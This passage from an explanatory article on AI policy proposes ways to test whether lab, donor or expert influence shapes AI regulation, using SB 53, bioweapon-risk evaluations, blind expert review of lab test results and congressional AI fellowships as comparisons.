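| Rules that would cost labs money, such as audits and liability | Weak or missing | Strict | As strict as the risk justifies |
| New results that show a smaller danger | Less concern if the labs also want fewer rules | Little change | Less concern |
| Judgements of experts with no ties to either group, who see all the data | Often different | Often different | Mostly the same |

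The first row is the easiest to check because it covers an issue on which the labs and the wider community want different things. SB 53 kept the frameworks that both groups supported but dropped the audits and liability that many safety advocates wanted. This points to influence from companies rather than donors or nonprofits. It doesn't show that the labs were responsible, since the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had also opposed the stricter rules.

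The second comparison needs evidence that contradicted someone's expectations. Early studies by RAND and OpenAI found that chatbots gave little or no help with biological weapons, and Anthropic later reported that its newer models gave substantial help. Officials who followed the evidence should have become less worried after the early results and more worried after the later ones. Officials who stayed equally worried throughout were probably relying on something else, though they could reasonably have expected future models to be more capable.

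For the third, a government could give the complete results of an AI lab's biology tests to virologists who have never worked for an AI lab or taken money from its donors, without naming the company or including its conclusion. If most of the virologists agreed with the lab, neither its reputation nor a shared outlook could easily explain why. The lab would have to hand over all its results, including tests that failed or gave awkward answers, because experts who saw only selected results might agree with the lab and still be wrong.

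Congressional fellowships allow another useful comparison, because different funders pay for people with similar skills to do similar jobs. A researcher could record which bills an office supported, which witnesses it suggested and what its member asked at hearings, before and after a fellow arrived. Because offices that ask for an AI fellow are already interested in AI, the fairest comparison would be with offices that asked for one and didn't get one.

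If offices with donor-funded and company-funded fellows changed in the same way, for example by asking for better access to test results, the fellows' expertise would be the most likely cause. If the offices came to differ on audits or liability, the funders' views would be a more plausible cause, although members might also have chosen fellows who already agreed with them. Assigning fellows by lottery would rule out that possibility. But there have been at most a few dozen such fellows in any year, so even a careful study might detect only a large effect.
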